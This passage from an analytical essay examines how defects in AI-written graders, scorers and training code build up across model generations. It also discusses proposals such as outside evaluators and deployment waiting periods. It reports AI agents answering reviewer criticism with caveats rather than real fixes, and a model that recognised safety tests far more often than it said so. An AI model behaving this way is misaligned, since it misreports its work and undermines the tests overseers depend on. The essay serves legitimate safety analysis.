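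Repetition can make things worse when the check is defective. Suppose agents try hundreds of training methods and a faulty scorer overrates long answers. The scorer passes its tests because they only confirm that it returns a number for each answer. Each round then favours methods that produce longer answers, and the researchers may discard a better method that didn't benefit from the bug.

Those who want people to keep reading the code see human understanding as evidence that does not depend on the automatic checks. Documentation by the agent that wrote the code is a poor substitute, since it may repeat the agent's misunderstanding. Supporters of human reading concede that understanding the code is not enough, because nobody can predict a trained model's behaviour by reading the program that trained it. Human reviewers also missed about half of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection.

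The disagreement is partly about which code people should read. The case for Cherny's approach is strong for a web page or an internal tool. Graders, data filters and safety-test scorers deserve closer reading, because their defects change results without causing a visible failure. The function that passed unreadable transcripts had one line of logic, and a reviewer who asked what it did with a missing verdict would have found the mistake. But if agents write thousands of new graders a week, people won't be able to read them all, and a laboratory will have to choose which ones to review.

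## Would defects slow automated AI development or make it more dangerous?

Defects could both slow automated AI development and make it more dangerous. Those that someone notices slow a laboratory down by using up time and computing power, while unnoticed ones cause no immediate delay and may carry over into the next model. The danger depends on how many defects pass from one generation of AI to the next, and on whether laboratories find errors in their safety tests as quickly as they find errors that hold back a model's abilities.

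### Errors passed from one generation to the next

Take the stock of escaped defects to be all those still affecting a laboratory's training pipeline, tests and monitors when it finishes a model. If a share *p* of them survives until the laboratory finishes the next model, then

next stock = *p* × present stock + new escaped defects

A defect survives if engineers keep reusing the faulty code, or if its effects reach the next model through training data, as ChatGPT's goblins did. If each generation adds 10 defects and a fraction *p* of all defects survives to the next, the total levels off at 10/(1 − *p*), where as many defects disappear as arrive. That is 20 defects if *p* is 0.5 and 100 if *p* is 0.9.

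The stock of defects never levels off if the amount of code keeps growing. It may also keep growing if defective models write more defective code. If each defect in the stock leads to an average of *f* extra escaped defects in the next generation, the stock grows without limit when *p* + *f* is 1 or more. The table shows the stock for a laboratory that starts with no defects.

| Assumptions | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Eventually |
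|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 41 | 65 | 100 |
| *p* = 0.9, *f* = 0.2 | 10 | 21 | 61 | 159 | No limit |
| *p* = 0.5, new code doubles each time | 10 | 25 | 213 | 6,827 | No limit |

Using a single value of *p* also obscures the difference between crashes and silent bugs. Suppose that nine of every ten new defects are easy to notice, with *p* = 0.5, and one is silent, with *p* = 0.98. After ten generations, silent bugs would make up about a third of the stock of defects.

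The values of *p* and *f* and the figure of 10 new defects are invented. Anthropic has published how fast its code output is growing, but that is only one of the factors in how many new defects escape. A laboratory could estimate *p* by checking what share of the defects it finds in one model's pipeline were already there for the previous model. If the number of defects is stable, that share equals *p*. This estimate would probably be too low, because the defects that survive longest are also the hardest to find. The long-lived silent bugs in PyTorch suggest that *p* can be high for bugs of that kind.

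### Unreliable work as a brake

Agents could run enough extra experiments to make up for the ones that defects ruin. Some people expect defects to limit automated AI development by themselves, because faulty experiments waste computing power and researchers have to repeat them. But if agents run *A* times as many experiments as people did and defects ruin a share *w* of them, the number of useful experiments changes by a factor of *A*(1 − *w*). If agents run five times as many experiments and 40% are wasted, there are still three times as many useful ones. The waste would have to reach 80% to cancel the gain.

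Lermen uses a simple growth model in which AI improves at a rate proportional to its present research capability, *C*. Adding wasted work to this model gives

d*C*/d*t* = *k*(1 − *w*)*C*

where *k* is the growth rate without waste. If half the work is wasted, capability takes twice as long to double, but it still grows exponentially. Growth could level off if *w* rose along with the stock of defects. Lermen also acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data or a shortage of hardware could prevent exponential growth.

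Defects in research code would not slow the supply of chips. Lermen assumes that the computing power available to AI doubles every seven months and the efficiency of algorithms every eight, so their product doubles about every 3.7 months. If defects halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the product would still double every 4.9 months.

If defects are slowing AI development, the effect has so far been too weak to stop Anthropic's progress from speeding up. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns. But much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where people can quickly spot wasted work and redo it.

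In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research with no clear score. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget to produce a paper. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

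The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to poorly chosen data and to conclusions the evidence did not support. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of the model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

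The agents had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, those systems never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Faults can therefore survive even when reviewers catch them, if nobody acts on the reviews.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The main failures were in judgement rather than code, so the experiment supports the view that unreliable research slows automation but does not show that bugs do.

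Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence on AI research is the NeurIPS experiment, in which all three took part, so their essay does not independently support its result. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

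Slow adoption gives people time to notice defects before they depend on a product. It offers less protection inside a laboratory, which can use a new model to work on its successor without waiting for hospitals or courts to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to rely less on alignment alone and more on resilience. Defences that limit harm whatever its cause would help even if nobody had found the defect responsible.

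### Capability work and safety work

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because capability gains are easier to score and verify. An agent can run a coding benchmark to check whether a change helped. Honesty is harder to score, partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, but probes of its internal activity found signs that it recognised the test in 29%.

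Lermen's argument extends to defects, although the paper does not model them. Suppose capability code and safety code each gain 10 escaped defects per generation, and *p* is 0.5 for capability code and 0.9 for safety code. The number of defects would settle at 20 in capability code and 100 in safety code. A laboratory equally careful with both could still end up with five times as many defects in its safety code, only because it noticed them later.

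In practice, capability and alignment differ less sharply in how easily they can be measured. Lermen's example of a clean capability measure is SWE-bench Verified, on which the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. But OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because of its faulty tests and leaked solutions. Some alignment problems also have usable measures, as Anthropic's automated researchers showed when they reduced deception and reward hacking in small models.

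The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capability research has evaluation problems too. If laboratories cannot tell good AI-written research from bad, they will be slower to automate capability research as well as alignment research, and companies in many industries will have a commercial reason to solve the problem. This reasoning fits the gradient accumulation bug, which could spoil training for any purpose, so capability researchers had their own reasons to fix it. It fits less well for a scorer that passes unreadable safety transcripts, because that defect does not hinder capability work.

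Carlsmith sees limits to this comfort. Mistakes in other fields may matter less, and solutions from the rest of science may arrive too late if AI progress is already very fast. Some alignment research may also be especially hard to evaluate. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge the results:

- **Number-go-up:** a clear measurement either improves or does not. Much capability research is like this.
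- **Normal science:** people can judge the work through experiments or mathematics. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here and is fairly optimistic about automating it.
- **Conceptual research:** people mostly have to think about whether an argument is right, as in philosophy. Carlsmith considers humanity's record here much weaker.

Bowkis and colleagues' warning about misleading safety assessments applies mainly to conceptual judgements. To address this problem, Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. This could succeed, but an undetected defect in the early tools could distort every later check that researchers made with them.

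### Could better models clear the backlog?

Better models might remove more defects than they add. Suppose that an AI reviewer checks all the code, old and new, once per generation and misses a share *m* of the defects. If new code contains *D* defects before review, *mD* of them escape, and the same share of the old ones survives. The stock then settles at

stock = *mD* / (1 − *m*)

In the CRBugBench tests, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 52.3% of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 missed 28.1%. At those rates, the stock would fall 64%, from 1.10*D* to 0.39*D*. New code would need to contain 2.8 times as many defects to cancel the improvement.

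Anthropic's code output per engineer may have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, which would outweigh this gain unless agents also made fewer mistakes per line. This formula, like the one for stages of testing, is probably too optimistic about bugs that have already escaped once. However, a laboratory can review its code more than once per generation, and agents can usually repair a defect once somebody has described it. Better models could therefore clear the backlog of defects that reviewers can recognise, but they would do little about wrong assumptions that the reviewers share.

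### Understanding the pipeline

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) makes four recommendations from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. The recommendations mainly target sabotage, misuse and theft, but some of the measures would also affect accidental errors.

| Recommendation | Likely effect on accidental errors |
|---|---|
| Thoroughly understand how AI systems are trained, tested and judged safe | Could reveal faulty graders, scorers and training data |
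| Detect AI agents that misuse large amounts of computing power | Could catch a runaway program, but not a bug in an approved training run |
| Quickly tell the home government about potentially catastrophic risks | Helps only after somebody has noticed the risk |
| Secure critical AI software against theft | Could close vulnerabilities, but would not correct wrong results |

Developers should have the first two measures in place by the time AI agents automate most internal research and engineering. By the paper's definition, a laboratory reaches that point when giving up its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Anthropic may already have reached it. The median respondent in its internal poll estimated a fourfold gain in output, which implies that giving up AI would reduce output by about three quarters. METR's estimates imply a smaller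 loss. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would slow progress by 40%.

The advice to understand the pipeline is the most useful against accidents and the hardest to follow. Clymer and colleagues want developers to inspect training data and oversee experimental code, and they advise against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A laboratory would also have to decide which parts of the pipeline are critical to safety. It might not count a grader for spreadsheet tasks as critical, yet graders of that kind received Claude's private reasoning.

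### Outside evaluators and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities so that work on its risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for US legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a limit on how quickly AI can help build its successors. Legislation has largely stalled, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

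Outside testing would help most if the testers wrote their own scoring programs, because a bug in the laboratory's scorer would then be unlikely to affect both results. It would help less if they and the laboratory used the same public benchmark or software library. Testers who see only the finished model may also detect a problem without being able to trace it to a line of code.

Evaluators inside the company could look for the cause. Amodei wants them to have roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. With that access, they could do the kind of training-record audit that would have caught Anthropic's larger chain-of-thought error.

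Outside evaluators can challenge a company's judgement of its own models, but the company can still limit what they publish. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review was about automated research in general and was not a search for defects. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's study of acceleration.

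The proposed speed limit is a waiting period during which a much stronger model is not allowed to help improve future models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's suggestion that the wait be 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will try 14 days. A wait reduces *p* if people use the time to find and fix defects. If half the remaining defects of some kind are discovered every *h* days, the share still hidden after *d* days is 2^(−*d*/*h*).

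| Time for half to come to light | Hidden after 14 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% | 25% | 13% |
| 88 days | 90% | 62% | 49% |
| 3 years | 99% | 96% | 94% |

The middle row uses the median delay between a faulty change and its repair in the Foresight-SWE tasks. Those defects were in public projects, where users could report them, and faults in a model that only a laboratory's staff can use might take longer to find. Even 90 days would not have been enough for the goblins, because OpenAI withdrew the personality that had encouraged them at least three months after it launched GPT-5.1.

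Critics mostly object that the waits would delay AI progress too little. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both analyses rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they are not independent. They also estimate the delay to AI progress, not the effect on accidental errors, which depends on what people check during the wait. Meanwhile, the previous model would keep writing code that also needs checking.

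Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter rule, under which a laboratory could use a new version of a model only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would begin when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of that exact version. This would also guard against a simple accident, in which a laboratory tests one version and then uses another. The proposal starts at 10 days and could rise to 90, partly because some problems appear only when models work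 for a long time or in large groups.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution are enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and wants a pause in AI research and development while the United States seeks an agreement with China. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause would prevent most new accidental defects while people worked on the existing ones. Defects that no existing check could detect would remain when development resumed, unless researchers used the time to invent better checks.
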